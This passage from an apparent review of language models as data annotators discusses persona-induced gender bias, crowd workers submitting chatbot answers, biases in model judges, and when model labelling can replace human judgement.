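All five models' labels agreed slightly more with women's labels than with men's, with or without a persona. The paper calls this a gender bias. But if the women's labels were more consistent with one another, they would have been easier for any model to match.

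More recent work suggests that personas can create a gender gap where human raters show almost none. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with people who had rated how offensive Reddit comments were. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's ratings were 0.003 above the overall average and men's were 0.006 above it. Among models trained to follow instructions, a prompt to answer as a woman raised ratings by 0.039, while a prompt to answer as a man lowered them by 0.004. The models seem to have reproduced a stereotype that women take offence more easily.

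Adding more detail about annotators to the prompt doesn't reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available characteristics on five open models. For toxicity, one to three characteristics improved agreement with people in four of the models, but none of the best combinations included gender. Using all eight characteristics was never best. Prompts that described annotators' attitudes gave similarly mixed results in the EDOS relabelling study.

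### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Workers paid for their own judgement may submit a language model's answer instead. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the share on Prolific at about a third.

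By 2025, suspected use of language models was far more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones on both platforms and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a model, and their counts may include people who used one only to correct their grammar.

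Researchers don't always remove model-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, about one in seven had included some in their data without marking them. Nine people admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

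All these studies concern written answers. Clicking "sexist" takes a second, so annotators have less reason to consult a chatbot, but a click has no writing style that could reveal they had used one. If two of three annotators copied their answers from the same chatbot, they would always outvote the third, and the dataset would record the result as a human majority. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study of posts about well-being, tried to prevent chatbot use by banning AI, blocking automated browsers and excluding labels from people who had copied the text.

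### Models that judge other models

Developers also use models to judge chatbots' answers, and the judge's prompt serves as the annotation guidelines. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to label which of two equally qualified candidates an answer favours. The prompt instructs the model to ignore condemnation, so an answer that predicts an employer will hire the man and calls this unfair still counts as favouring the man. That rule suits a study of predictions, but reusing the labels to train a chatbot might teach it not to describe discrimination.

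*BiasScope* (2026) lists two gender biases in model judges, a preference for answers that fit stereotypes and a preference for certain pronouns, but the list doesn't include their size. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) provides some evidence against a strong effect of gendered words. The researchers replaced words such as "woman" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge the texts again. The pattern of results across 19 categories barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. But a rank correlation could stay high even if every difference between women and men shrank by half.

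### Consistency, exposure and variety

A model doesn't get tired or upset, and it can apply one prompt to millions of comments. Each annotator of the parliamentary speeches spent about 40 hours on 300 of them. At that rate, all 6,531 would have taken each annotator about 870 hours. The case for using a model is stronger for material like the descriptions of sexual abuse that Sama's workers read for OpenAI, because every passage a model labels could be one fewer for a person to read.

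People still need to check the model by reading a random sample of the material, not just the cases on which models disagree. Agreement between models also depends on the prompt. When Magnossão de Paula and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions on 20 tweets, the share on which all three models agreed ranged from 55% to 75%.

Labelling with a language model loses the variety of human judgement. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost none, so even asking it several times would rarely produce the fourth woman's rating.

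A model is a better substitute for annotators who apply a fixed rule than for annotators whose own opinions are the data. Even when annotators apply a fixed rule, a project can keep the model from influencing them by collecting their labels before showing them the model's. The project should also record which labels came from a model, so that later developers don't mistake them for independent human opinions.
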